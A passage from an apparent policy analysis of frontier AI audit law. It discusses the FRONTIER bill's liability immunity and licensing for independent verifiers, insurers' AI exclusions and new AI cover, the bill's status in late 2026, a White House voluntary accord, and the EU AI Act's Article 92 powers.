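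The verifier's immunity is easier to defend because the developer would remain fully liable, and a company with more than $5 billion in revenue can pay victims far more than its verifier could. The earlier calculation about the solvent tank's signatory also suggested that the threat of damages does little to make someone careful when the possible harm far exceeds what they can pay.

One argument against immunity is that victims might not be fully compensated, since even a very large developer might not survive a trillion-dollar claim. Immunity also removes an insurer's reason to check an IVO's work and the chance that a lawsuit will force internal documents into the open. An IVO would then mainly have to fear losing its licence, apart, presumably, from prosecution for lying to a federal agency.

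### How much work the licence could do

On paper, losing its licence is a serious threat to an IVO. The FRONTIER bill's licensing rules would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. Nobody would have to prove negligence. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the models failed because the developer did not carry out that remedy.

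Officials would first have to establish that a model had failed, which would again require an uncertain weighing of benefits against risks. A catastrophe wouldn't prove failure, because an unlikely disaster can happen even when the risk was acceptable. Without a catastrophe, the IVO could defend its estimate against the department's for years.

The exception could also encourage IVOs to write long lists of recommendations. An IVO that flagged forty weaknesses would probably include the one that mattered, but the developer wouldn't know which to deal with first. British assessors faced a similar temptation to condemn walls that were probably safe. The bill reduces the temptation for IVOs a little, because the IVO must later sign an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate, and it can't easily call the response adequate if thirty of its own recommendations are still open.

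There may be work for only a few IVOs, because only a handful of companies spend enough to count as very large developers. If the department had licensed three IVOs and revoked one's licence, the other two would have to take on that IVO's clients quickly, and officials might hesitate to revoke a licence for that reason alone. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

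Congress could choose something between full liability and near-total immunity. It could cap the damages an IVO could owe and require insurance up to the cap, as it did for nuclear power. It could also end the immunity after a few years. By then, insurers might be more willing to cover the work if California's working groups, or the regulations under this bill, had produced a written method like the British one for assessing walls.

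### What insurers exclude and what they offer

For now, some insurers are seeking to limit their cover for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

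WR Berkley's proposed exclusion matters most for auditors, because it was meant for professional liability policies, among others, and applied to anyone's use or development of AI. An auditing firm with that clause in its policy could be uninsured for a claim about a client's model, even if the firm used no AI.

Other companies have started selling insurance for AI. Armilla, a Canadian firm, offers policies, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and audits against that standard.

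These products are for businesses that sell or use AI, whose losses are mostly small and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. An IVO would need cover for its opinion that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. Insurers have no past claims to help them price that cover, and a single event could produce claims against every policy at once.

### The FRONTIER bill since October 2026

The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved that summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

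Since then, the argument has been mostly about state law. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. If it passed in that form, Illinois's first audit might never take place. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from June, also combined IVOs with limits on state law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

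On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only less protective state laws. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It was therefore unclear whether IVOs would keep their immunity.

Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing,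 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He also wants to let states be stricter than the federal government.

If a federal audit law passes, a developer could satisfy Illinois's SB 315 by complying with the federal law. The state would have to designate that law, which must require outside audits at least roughly as strict as SB 315's.

### The White House accord and the European Commission

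At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company would not break any law by ignoring its auditor.

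Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when a developer's documents aren't enough to show compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The developer must give access to the model, including its source code if the Commission asks for it. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

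The Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model before release, so in practice it may rely heavily on what developers submit, much as EPA relies on engineers for oil-spill plans. The Act also sets no numerical limit on risk, so the Commission would face the same problem that private reviewers can't solve. But a Commission official who thinks a safety argument is weak can test the model and order changes. Under the FRONTIER bill, an American official with the same doubts could order another private assessment, but could stop the model only by finding that a catastrophe was a present or impending risk.
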